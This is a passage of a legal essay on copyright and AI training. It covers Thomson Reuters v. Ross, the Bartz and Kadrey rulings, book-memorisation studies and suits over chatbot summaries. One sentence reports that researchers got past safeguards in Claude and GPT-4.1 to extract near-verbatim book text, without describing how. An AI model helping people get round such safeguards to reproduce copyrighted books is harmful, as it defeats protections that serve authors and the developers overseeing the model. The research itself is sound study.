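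The number 2,243 came indirectly from Ross's own expert, who said that the memo questions for 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. That pattern suggests copying. In the invented example, the question shares nearly every word with the headnote and hardly any with the judge's remarks about Mrs Doyle. Bibas compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying for 2,243 of the headnotes. He felt qualified to judge similarity without an expert because he was himself "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes", as he wrote in a passage that Frankfurt Kurnit quotes.

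Thomson Reuters could prove without a trial that 2,243 headnotes were copied, but Ross's writers used more than that. On appeal, Ross stopped disputing that LegalEase and the subcontractor had copied headnotes, and it accepted responsibility for what they did.

### Bibas changes his mind

In September 2023, Bibas left it to a jury to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright, as Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* reports, and he wasn't ready to decide fair use either. In February 2025 he changed course, writing that "wisdom does not always find me," and decided both points for Thomson Reuters without a trial.

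In his 2025 ruling, he compared a headnote editor to a sculptor, who makes something new from a block of marble by choosing what to cut away. On that reasoning, the ABA Journal reports, even a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words deserves copyright protection, because the editor selected them.

On fair use, Bibas found that the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the headnotes and the amount used favoured Ross. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) quotes his view that Ross took the headnotes "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research ...". He also counted possible harm to a market for AI training data, according to Mintz's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* (2025). At both sides' request, he then let the Third Circuit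 review originality and fair use before the rest of the case finished.

### Are headnotes original?

The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that they had a "creative spark", which is all the Supreme Court has required since *Feist*. An editor has to choose which points of law in an opinion matter and how to word them.

Westlaw's editors use the same learning and judgment that Hardwicke looked for in *Gyles v. Wilcox*. In that case, the abridger's skill protected Wilcox against a claim by the bookseller who had published the longer work. Thomson Reuters needed no such protection, because nobody owns court opinions. It instead used its editors' judgment as the basis for a copyright claim against a rival.

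The court didn't go as far as Bibas. It left open whether copyright covers a headnote that repeats a court's words verbatim, because none of the 2,243 did. That could matter a lot in a later case, since Westlaw tells its editors to follow a court's language where they can. A company accused of copying verbatim headnotes could still argue that it took only the judge's words. The court also didn't address whether the Key Number System, Westlaw's scheme for classifying points of law, is original, because Ross never argued the point in its briefs.

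### The objection from merger

Critics of the ruling think the court should have applied merger, the rule that nobody can own one of the few ways of expressing an idea. Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work widely read, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had misunderstood merger and harmed fair use. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), several of Westlaw's smaller competitors had already told the court that a single headnote isn't original, and that merger would rule out protection even if it were.

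In the landlord example, an accurate one-sentence statement of the rule has to mention a landlord, rent, a breach and the loss of a right. A writer can change the order, or say "waives" instead of "gives up", but can change little else without making the statement wrong. Westlaw has about 28 million headnotes. If copyright covers each of them, the critics can fairly ask how much room other people have to state the same law briefly.

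Merger would also weaken the evidence of copying. If there are only a few good ways to state a rule, two lawyers who have never seen each other's work will often write nearly the same sentence.

But merger is a poor fit for the 2,243 headnotes selected in this case, because each differed significantly from the opinion it came from. There were therefore at least two ways to express each point, the judge's and the editor's. The judge's version may have been long or tied to the facts, which leaves open how many short versions were possible. Copyright forbids copying, so a lawyer who reads an opinion and happens to write the same sentence as a Westlaw editor does not infringe. Ross's memo writers could have avoided the problem by working from the opinions alone, but they had the headnotes in front of them.

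The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and several library groups proposed as a compromise that any protection for headnotes be thin, as it is for news stories. That would help someone who reworded a headnote, but it would have helped Ross less, because its memo questions were very close to the original headnotes.

### What was the copying for?

*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the June 2026 argument on fair use. Ross stressed that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them to train software that showed lawyers something else.

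The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but it focused more on the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a product that would do the same. The court therefore called the copying "minimally transformative, at best", a phrase quoted in Markus Brinsa's account of the ruling, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

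Much depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose of the use. Teaching software to rank passages is quite different from telling a reader what a court decided, but both can be described as "helping people find the law." Ross's advertising made the broad description hard to dispute, because it compared Ross directly with Westlaw and offered prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Ross might not have done much better with the narrow description, because Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

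Ross also relied on the Google Books decision. The Third Circuit replied that searching books has a different purpose from reading them and may lead people to buy them, whereas Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The list of names taken from the Times Index in *Roxbury* was useless without that index, but a lawyer who subscribed to Ross could cancel Westlaw, and some firms switched.

### Ease and necessity

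In several software cases, courts have allowed a company to copy a program because it had to copy it to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect, such as those that let other programs work with it. Ross argued that its copying was similar. But the unprotected material it wanted was the law itself, and it already had ten million judicial opinions. LegalEase's writers could have written questions about passages in those opinions, but they used headnotes because that was quicker. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying."

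Saving labour isn't a very good reason to excuse Ross's copying, because nearly every copyist saves time. The defendants in the *Twin Peaks* and Nikkei cases could have given the same reason. It may seem odd to hold the saved labour against Ross, since *Feist* stopped courts from protecting effort for its own sake and Westlaw can't own its editors' labour. But the court had already decided that Ross copied protected expression, and was considering whether to excuse that copying.

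A better objection is that necessity is too strict a test for a use that shows no protected expression to anyone. Authors Alliance (2025) argued in its brief that the law on intermediate copying is not limited to computer programs, and that copying to extract facts and ideas is highly transformative even when the product doesn't reproduce the original. Sag (2025) also criticised the reasoning on necessity in Bibas's 2025 ruling.

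These arguments would be more persuasive if the headnotes had contained facts that Ross couldn't find elsewhere. The rule about landlords and rent was in the opinion, so Ross didn't need the headnote to learn it. A developer who wanted software to recognise how a particular novelist writes dialogue, however, might have no free alternative to that novelist's books. The Third Circuit's reasoning about ease would not settle that case, although the developer would still need a purpose different from the novelist's.

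### Amount and market harm

The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, because they were published and largely factual.

On the amount taken, Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's headnotes. (That must include headnotes outside the ruling, since the 2,243 in the ruling are only about 0.008 percent of Westlaw's 28 million.) The court didn't think the percentage mattered. It treated each headnote as a complete work, much as the Second Circuit had given each of Nikkei's articles its own copyright, and said that because the opinions were free, Ross had taken more than it needed.

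This was the main change from Bibas's fair use ruling. He had counted the amount copied in Ross's favour because its customers never saw a headnote. Bibas would give some credit to an AI developer that keeps training copies out of public view, but the Third Circuit may give it very little unless it also has a transformative purpose.

Market harm was simpler, because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in Westlaw's own market. Thomson Reuters had also claimed harm to an emerging market in licences for training data, but that theory is circular in the same way as the argument about licence fees in *TVEyes*. The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw isn't circular. It includes the firms that switched and the Ross executives who hoped they would.

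The court also wrote in a footnote that Ross's conduct counted against it, to whatever extent good faith still matters. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with the login details of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while pretending to practise alone, and another used a student account without revealing where he worked. This conduct does not seem to have decided the case, because Ross would still have copied the headnotes to compete with Westlaw even if it had never misled anyone.

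### *ASTM v. UpCodes*

Two months before the argument, the Third Circuit had decided another fair use case about legal materials, and Ross relied heavily on it. UpCodes runs a website where people can read building codes. Some of these codes incorporate technical standards written by ASTM, a private organisation that had sued UpCodes for copying them.

On April 27, 2026, the Third Circuit (2026) ordered both sides in the Ross case to explain how the *UpCodes* decision affected the appeal. According to the court's transcript, Ross's lawyer began his oral argument with *UpCodes*, saying it required the judges to "summarily reverse" Bibas on fair use.

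In both cases, a private organisation wrote the text, and a newcomer used it in a product that helps people find out what the law is. But when a government adopts a technical standard as law, a builder has to obey it and may need its exact words to know what it requires, whereas nobody has to obey a headnote. A lawyer who wants the exact law reads the opinion, which Ross could supply without Westlaw's help. Ross was right that public access to the law matters in a fair use case, but that supports publishing the opinions much more than it supports copying the headnotes.

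Ross also argued that its product would widen access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI development, but neither argument changed the result.

### How far does the ruling reach?

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She also noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages that judges had already written. The court therefore did not have to consider a model that can write its own summaries, or one that might reproduce its training text.

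Madigan nevertheless thinks the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI companies. His reading is unsurprising, since he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters (2025), but it is at least partly right. Ross showed its customers no protected text and still lost, so a developer can't win in the Third Circuit merely by showing that its copying was internal. If a company trained a chatbot on Westlaw's headnotes and sold it to lawyers as a replacement for Westlaw, it would probably be in a worse position than Ross, because the chatbot could also write summaries that compete with the headnotes.

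Madigan's reading is less convincing for a general-purpose model. Ross used the headnotes for one product, which competed with their owner in a single market. A developer that trains a model on millions of books can argue that most people use it for things no book does, such as fixing a spreadsheet. The Third Circuit did not decide whether that would be transformative enough. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

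### Ross's remaining options

After the ruling, the Third Circuit gave Ross until November 3 to ask for a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). Ross then asked the full court to reconsider the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

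The court refused on December 2 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). Ross's lawyers said they would petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of the petitions it receives. If it takes this case, it could decide for the first time whether training an AI system on copyrighted text can be fair use. If it declines, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand, and the parties will still have to resolve whatever Bibas's partial judgment left undecided.

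## Is training a generative model like making an abridgment?

Ross's software could only show lawyers passages that judges had already written. A generative model writes new text, so its developer can try a comparison that would not have helped Ross, with the abridger who reads a long book and writes a short one. The argument would run like this:

1. Anyone may read a whole book and publish a shorter account of it.
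2. Training does much the same thing, since the software goes through whole books and keeps something far smaller.
3. A court should therefore treat the developer like an abridger and ask only whether the output copies the books.

If a judge accepted this argument, the developer would usually win, because most of what a chatbot writes resembles no particular book. But the argument overstates what abridgers may do and does not cover the copies that developers make before a model has written anything. Developers have better precedents in a few cases about software and library search.

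### What an abridger may do

In London in 1774, anyone could publish a genuine abridgment of someone else's book. In the United States today, abridging a living novelist's book requires permission or a fair use defence. A developer who convinced a judge that training is exactly like abridging would therefore have shown that authors have control over training.

There is still a narrower freedom to restate a text's facts and ideas in new words, as Comline did in one of its abstracts of Nikkei's articles. Developers usually argue something closer to this, saying that a model learns facts, grammar and how people put sentences together, and that nobody owns those. Even if they are entirely right, a developer has to copy the whole book before the model can learn from it, whereas Comline's staff could get the facts by reading the newspaper.

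### Four copies of every book

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over nine books, including Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* and Johnson's *The Feather Thief*. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup described what happened to a book once Anthropic had chosen it for training:

- Engineers copied it from the company's library into a training set.
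- They made a cleaned copy, without headers, page numbers and other repetitive text.
- They turned the cleaned copy into a string of numbers, each standing for a short run of characters called a token, and copied that string repeatedly during training.
- The trained model, according to the authors, held a compressed copy of its own.

Anthropic admitted that even estimating the total number of copies would be impractical. Only the cleaning shortened a book in a way that resembles abridgment, and it removed almost nothing that a reader would miss.

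Meta did not deny copying either. Thirteen authors, among them the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued the company over the training of its Llama models. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books. Its defense was fair use, and Judge Vince Chhabria noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta did not dispute the plaintiffs' basic case of infringement.

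### How much of a book stays in the model?

An abridgment of a biography keeps the outline of one person's life, while a model mostly keeps patterns that run through many texts. Chhabria illustrated this with an image generator. If the Golden Gate Bridge were the only bridge in its training data, it would probably respond to a request for a bridge with an orange-red suspension bridge. If the data also included pictures of ten thousand other bridges, the output would be unlikely to resemble any particular bridge.

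Like Stable Diffusion, Llama 3.1 70B is too small to store all of its training data. The model, which Meta released in 2024, has only one weight for every 214 tokens of its training text. But training doesn't divide that capacity evenly among texts, because a famous book that people have quoted and reposted all over the web appears in the training text far more often than an obscure one.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much text from books in the Books3 collection could be extracted from models whose weights anyone can download. For each passage, they gave a model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for passages that covered 42 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.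 The test is demanding because a model has to give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6 percent to have an even chance of getting 50 in a row right.

The results varied widely by model and by book. The figure for the same book was only 4.4 percent with Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B's figure was 0.13 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named author in the suit against Meta. Cooper and colleagues concluded that even the largest models had not memorised most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely.

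In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of a book four commercial models would reproduce in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter book, the figures were 95.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for xAI's Grok 3 and 4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These percentages are not comparable with the 42 percent for Llama, which came from a different test. The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in Gemini or Grok. Newer models have since replaced all four.

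The evidence in *Kadrey* was much weaker. Meta's expert never got more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books out of any Llama model, and the plaintiffs' own expert got 50 tokens in only 60 percent of her tests, even with the model most prone to reproducing the text. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read those books. That fits the result for *Sandman Slim*. J.K. Rowling, who was not a plaintiff, could have presented much stronger evidence.

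### Is the model itself a condensed copy?

An abridgment drops most of the author's words and keeps the story or argument. A model that has memorised *1984* is closer to the opposite, because it stores the words compactly and in order. It is more like a compressed computer file, and compressing a novel doesn't remove its copyright protection. The Copyright Act's definition of a copy includes objects from which a person can reproduce a work only with a machine, so it doesn't matter that the weights look like meaningless numbers.

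If a model can reproduce almost none of a book's sentences, as with *Sandman Slim*, its author would have to show that the model stores protected expression in some other form, such as the detailed plot. A model might therefore be a copy of one book but not of another, even if it was trained on both in the same way.

Legal scholars tend to take more sweeping positions. Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argues in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that training encodes works into the model token by token, that developers do not discard them afterwards, and that the model depends on them for everything it produces. Edward Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, disagrees, arguing that memorisation inside a model should not infringe unless the model produces a matching output.

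The memorisation studies raise problems for both Charlesworth and Lee. Charlesworth's description fits *1984* much better than *Sandman Slim*. Lee's rule would excuse a model that contains a whole novel as long as nobody extracts it, but the statute forbids making copies as well as showing them to people. His point is a better argument for fair use than for the claim that no copy exists. The Copyright Office's intermediate position, that weights infringe only where they retain substantial protected expression, fits the evidence best. A German court has found song lyrics "reproducibly included in the models", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

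*Bartz* left open whether a model is an unauthorised abridgment, because Alsup did not need to decide it. He assumed for the purposes of his ruling that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, and he held that training was fair use anyway. The authors had also told him that they were suing only over the right to reproduce their books, not over the right to make derivative works.

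### Copying that the public never sees

Developers' best precedents are the cases on intermediate copying. One is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers copied the code of several Sega games, converted it into a form they could read, and worked out what the console required before writing their own games. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that this kind of copying can infringe even when the final product does not. That contradicts the idea that a court should look only at the final product. The judges then excused the copying as fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the unprotected parts of the code and no other way to reach them. They did so even though Accolade's new games would compete with Sega's.

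In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had pooled scans of more than ten million works. A search for a word showed which pages of which books contained it, but none of the text. The Second Circuit held that copying whole books to build this search tool was fair use, and so was giving the full text to people whose disabilities kept them from reading print. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend points out that Alsup relied partly on this case.

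The next year the same court approved Google Books, which showed short snippets as well. The judges accepted that a snippet might occasionally cost an author a sale. For example, a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find the year in a snippet and never open the biography. But copyright doesn't protect facts such as that year. Google also let researchers track how often words and phrases had appeared in books over the centuries. That tool resembles training more than the snippets do, since the software processed whole books and gave the public only statistics.

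Charlesworth argues that courts excused copying for practical ends such as searching, indexing and making programs work together, whereas AI developers copy expression for its own value. Alsup's findings support her. He wrote that Anthropic prized books for their "creative expressions" and wanted examples of "good writing" that an editor would approve of. Accolade copied Sega's games to make its own games run on Sega's console, so the quality of Sega's games didn't matter to it.

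A developer can answer that a model trained on good writing mostly retains methods that copyright doesn't cover, such as how to order an explanation or keep up suspense. I find that answer convincing for most books, but it needs evidence about what a particular model retained, and it fails for a book the model can recite. The Copyright Office did not accept it as a general answer in its May 2025 report, which rejected the description of training as "non-expressive" because language models absorb how authors choose and arrange their words.

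Copying was also less necessary for Anthropic than for Accolade, which had no other way to learn what the console required. Alsup found that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books, or without any books at all, if it had spent more on things like staff writers and computing. He didn't hold that against Anthropic, but a judge bound by the Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*, which said that ease does not justify copying, might well do so.

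### Two judges on the purpose of training

Alsup called the use of the books "transformative — spectacularly so". The plaintiffs had compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, and argued that they could forbid the training. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that an author can charge for a copy of a book, but not each time a reader remembers it or draws on it to write something new. He also compared Anthropic's models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. That is close to how judges pictured a good abridger in 1741.

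His ruling depended on what users saw. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and Alsup compared these to Google's limits on snippets. If infringing text did reach users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case". Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already on the market when he ruled. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment shows how much depended on the filters, though it doesn't show that ordinary users were getting novels from the model.

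Alsup distinguished the trial ruling against Ross because Ross's tool was not generative. He preferred *White v. West* (2014), in which Judge Rakoff, who later ruled on the KinderGuides, found fair use. Alsup thought its facts were much like training a tool to produce "fresh legal writing". The comparison is weak because West and LexisNexis had put lawyers' briefs into databases for other lawyers to search, and those databases, like Ross's tool, were not generative.

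Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria also found training "highly transformative", but he rejected the comparison with a human reader. He wrote that predicting missing words billions or trillions of times is "not how a human reads a book". He considered training transformative because people use Llama to edit emails, translate documents, find recipes and write code, whereas they read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education.

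Chhabria's reasoning is easier to apply to new cases because it doesn't require a judge to decide whether software reads. It also allows for differences between products. In a footnote, he wrote that training would be less transformative if a company designed its model to produce works that replace the originals. On this view, a general assistant would have a stronger defence than a model trained on romance novels to write more of them.

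Both rulings make the comparison with abridgment look like a poor argument for developers to use. *Warhol* had already weakened the fair use case for abridgments. Meta won on the question of purpose because people use Llama for many things that a novel can't do, so its lawyers would have gained nothing by calling Llama a very short version of the books.

### Do competing books count as harm?

Chhabria used biographies of Lyndon Johnson to illustrate how AI might affect authors' markets. If people can use a model trained on copyrighted biographies to produce endless new ones, Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* will probably keep its readers, but less famous biographies may lose theirs. He thought the same could happen to typical romance and spy novels, but that memoirs might be safer because people choose them for who wrote them. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge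 Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes his suggestion that AI-generated books might also stop "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

This is the theory of market dilution. The harm comes from the number of new biographies and how cheaply people can make them, even if none copies a sentence from an old one.

Alsup had already rejected the idea. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an "explosion of competing works", and said copyright law does not address that kind of harm. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy" because one person with a model can produce any number of books, far more than a class of children would write in their lifetimes.

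Meta still won. The plaintiffs had hardly mentioned dilution and offered no evidence that Llama's output would hurt sales of their books. They had argued instead that Llama could reproduce small pieces of their books, which the tests had mostly disproved, and that they had lost fees for licensing the books as training data. Chhabria held, as Alsup did, that authors have no right to that licensing market. In a slide for a talk, the law professor Contreras (2026) attributed Meta's victory to "poor lawyering". Chhabria wrote that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and that training without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

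Market dilution is hard to reconcile with the older decisions on shortened works. In the cases on study guides and news abstracts, judges counted lost sales only when copied expression had caused them. Samuel Johnson assumed that a general textbook condensed from specialist works was lawful, though such a book would be a small case of dilution.

A reasonable reply is that an author who writes a textbook from facts she has read needs no defence, so no court weighs the harm she does, whereas a developer has copied whole books and is asking a court to excuse it. Under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider the effect of "the use", and one effect of copying thousands of romance novels may be a machine that fills the romance market. Bruni notes that in earlier technology cases a transformative use was more likely to serve a separate market, so courts had less reason to consider transformative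 uses that compete in the same market.

An author would still have trouble proving that her own book made a difference. If Meta had left out the thirteen plaintiffs' books, Llama would almost certainly have written spy novels just as well from the many others it had, and the plaintiffs would have faced the same competition. A class action for most authors in a genre would be stronger than a suit by any one of them. *Sega* is another obstacle in California, because the Ninth Circuit excused copying that enabled Accolade to release competing games. But Accolade released only a handful of games, and its copying would have looked worse if it had released thousands a day.

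The Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in its report, published the month before the two rulings, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Lee argues that the theory is unconstitutional because it treats new, non-infringing works as a harm merely for belonging to the same genre as the training data. That objection is more persuasive for works by human authors who read widely than for works that depend on millions of unlicensed copies, though a court might still share Lee's worry that authors would gain some control over a whole genre.

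The Office expected that whether training is fair use would depend on the kind of training. It thought that a noncommercial research project whose output reproduces none of the training works would probably be fair use, and that a company's copying of vast numbers of works to produce competing content probably would not be, especially if the company got them illegally. Most commercial models fall in between. The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop for now without government intervention.

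### The cases still waiting

Neither 2025 ruling will produce an appeals court decision on fair use soon. *Bartz* has settled, and Contreras reported in July 2026 that there had been no early appeal in *Kadrey*, which was heading for trial on other issues. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 113 US copyright suits against AI companies by May 2026. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross is still the only appeals ruling on fair use in AI training.

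A suit by music publishers against Anthropic may test the points that *Bartz* left open. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop the company from training on their lyrics while the case went on. She called fair use in training "an open question" (quoted in Sookman, *AI copyright litigation*, 2025). The publishers now want her to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs. They say that Claude supplied copies of lyrics on request, along with distorted versions and AI-written substitutes, and that AI-written lyrics are diluting the market on streaming services (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026).

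The publishers therefore have an argument even if the judge looks only at output. The authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no comparable evidence of infringing output. A song lyric is also short enough that a model may reproduce most of it in a few lines, while fifty tokens are a tiny fraction of a novel.

Judge Lee's view is hard to predict. On October 21, 2026, she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On November 4 a judge dismissed the publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them amend the complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement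 Claims, For Now*).

The largest group of cases is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling together the suits that authors and newspapers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers alone claim 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI (2026) asked for summary judgment against the authors on September 4, and the authors filed their own motion, the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), the next day. In March, Stein had moved the deadline for the final briefs to November 6.

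The United States (2026) sided with OpenAI in a brief warning that a mistaken view of fair use would hold back scientific progress. It cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. The disproof is evidence of a public benefit, but it is little evidence of whether the same model competes with novelists. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replied that Google Books and the reverse-engineering cases differ from AI training, that *Warhol* has undermined the decisions OpenAI relies on, and that a market in training licences now exists.

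Stein must follow the Second Circuit, whose Google Books ruling will help OpenAI. The newspapers will benefit from its *TVEyes* ruling on lost licence fees, which both California judges refused to count as harm in training cases. If the newspapers can show that ChatGPT reproduces or closely paraphrases their articles, Stein will also have to address *Nihon*, in which the Second Circuit ruled against close paraphrases of news stories. By early December 2026, neither he nor Judge Lee had ruled on fair use.

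## When does an AI-written summary infringe?

Even if Judge Stein rules that OpenAI could train its models on books and newspapers without permission, some of ChatGPT's answers may still infringe. A novelist can compare a chatbot's summary with her novel, just as the owners of *Twin Peaks* compared a guidebook with their scripts. If the summary takes enough of her expression, the company needs a defence, as it would if a person had written the summary.

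Judges in the federal trial court in Manhattan made this comparison three times in 2025. Each time the defendant had moved to dismiss, so the judge decided only whether the claim could go forward.

### News in bullet points

The Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), a nonprofit news organisation, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copied passages in AI output, which it called "regurgitations", and detailed summaries, which it called "abridgments". OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the direct infringement claim only as it applied to the abridgments.

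In his April 4 opinion, Stein found CIR's definition of an abridgment "somewhat opaque" (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Most of CIR's examples were bulleted lists of an article's main points. A judge can decide similarity at this early stage if no reasonable jury could find the two texts similar, and Stein decided that none could. He relied on *Nihon*, the ruling on Comline's news abstracts. The chatbots had reported CIR's facts in a different arrangement, with different sentences and phrasing. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so CIR can't rewrite and refile it.

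In the same opinion, Stein dismissed the "hot news" claims of *The New York Times* and a group of papers led by the *Daily News*. They had argued that OpenAI and Microsoft were free-riding on their reporting to produce text of the same general kind. Neither theory therefore succeeded for a publisher whose facts ChatGPT restated in new words.

Robert Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, found long verbatim extracts in two of the summaries in the case, which together run to about a dozen pages. Stein did not mention these extracts in the analysis. The judges in *Nihon* compared each abstract with its own article, and under that approach the two outputs should have been examined separately. CIR can presumably still pursue them as regurgitations.

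### *A Game of Thrones* in 580 words

Six months later Stein ruled on a class action by authors including George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and David Baldacci. OpenAI said their complaint attached no examples of infringing output. At a hearing on October 8, according to the law firm Banner Witcoff, it also argued that the complaint was about the copying of the books, not ChatGPT's summaries. Stein accepted examples the authors filed in response to OpenAI's motion, and on October 27 he let the claim go forward.

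He discussed two outputs in detail. One summarised Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*. According to Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits are Coming* (2025), the summary covered Ned Stark's appointment as Hand, the boy Bran's fall after he sees something he shouldn't, the hatching of Daenerys's dragons, and Jon Snow's service in the Night's Watch. The other outlined an alternative sequel to a later book in the series. ChatGPT called the sequel "A Dance with Shadows" and filled it with Martin's characters and settings.

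Stein used the same test as in CIR's case, comparing only the parts of the original that copyright protects. In a novel, those parts include the plot, the characters and the setting. He wrote that an observer "could easily conclude" that the summary was substantially similar to the book. He cited *Twin Peaks* and *Colting* as precedents, although he called ChatGPT's summaries "admittedly less detailed" than the ones in those cases.

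OpenAI had cited Stein's ruling against CIR. He answered in a footnote that the news summaries in that case had repeated only elements that copyright does not protect, such as facts (IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025)). He did not go through the authors' remaining examples, most of which he called "significantly less detailed" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025)). The authors' claim could survive the motion as long as some outputs might infringe. Stein also said he was taking no view on fair use.

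### Eight paragraphs out of ten

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells businesses a family of models called Command, which can retrieve documents and use them to write answers. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*, sued Cohere. They alleged that a feature called "Under the Hood" showed users full copies of the retrieved articles, including some behind paywalls.

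The publishers attached 75 examples of Command's answers. They said that 50 included verbatim copies and that the other 25 mixed copied passages with close paraphrase. In one example, Command responded to the prompt "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter" with eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article, with very minor changes.

The publishers' first claim was that Cohere itself had infringed their copyrights. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss only the part of this claim about what the publishers called "substitutive summaries", not the part about verbatim copies. It borrowed Stein's language from the CIR case to argue that Command's summaries differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure". McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, agreed that Cohere could republish the facts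 but found that the example summaries contradicted Cohere's description. Cohere also read *Nihon* as generally allowing a summary to copy about 20 percent of an article, but McMahon replied that the judges in that case had expressly refused to set such a limit.

Cohere also asked McMahon to dismiss the publishers' trademark claims and their claim that it was responsible for its users' infringement, and she refused. The publishers' investigators had written the prompts, in breach of Cohere's terms of service, and Cohere argued that no genuine user would do the same. That objection will matter more later in the case. McMahon answered that outsiders can't see what customers do in private. She also noted the allegation that Cohere promoted Command as a way to get the news, and that its free online demo opened with a ready-made request to summarise recent technology stories.

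### Do the three rulings fit together?

The results are mostly consistent. Once the facts are set aside, the bulleted lists contained very little of CIR's writing, while Command's answer about undecided voters contained most of the *New Yorker* writer's sentences. Martin's novel contains few facts because he invented nearly everything in it. ChatGPT could therefore write the same kind of list about a real prison and a fictional one, and only the list about the fictional prison would be likely to infringe.

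The judges were less consistent about how many infringing examples a plaintiff needs. The authors and the publishers won because some of their examples were close enough to the originals. CIR lost its whole exhibit even though, if Diab is right, two of the outputs in it contained long copied passages.

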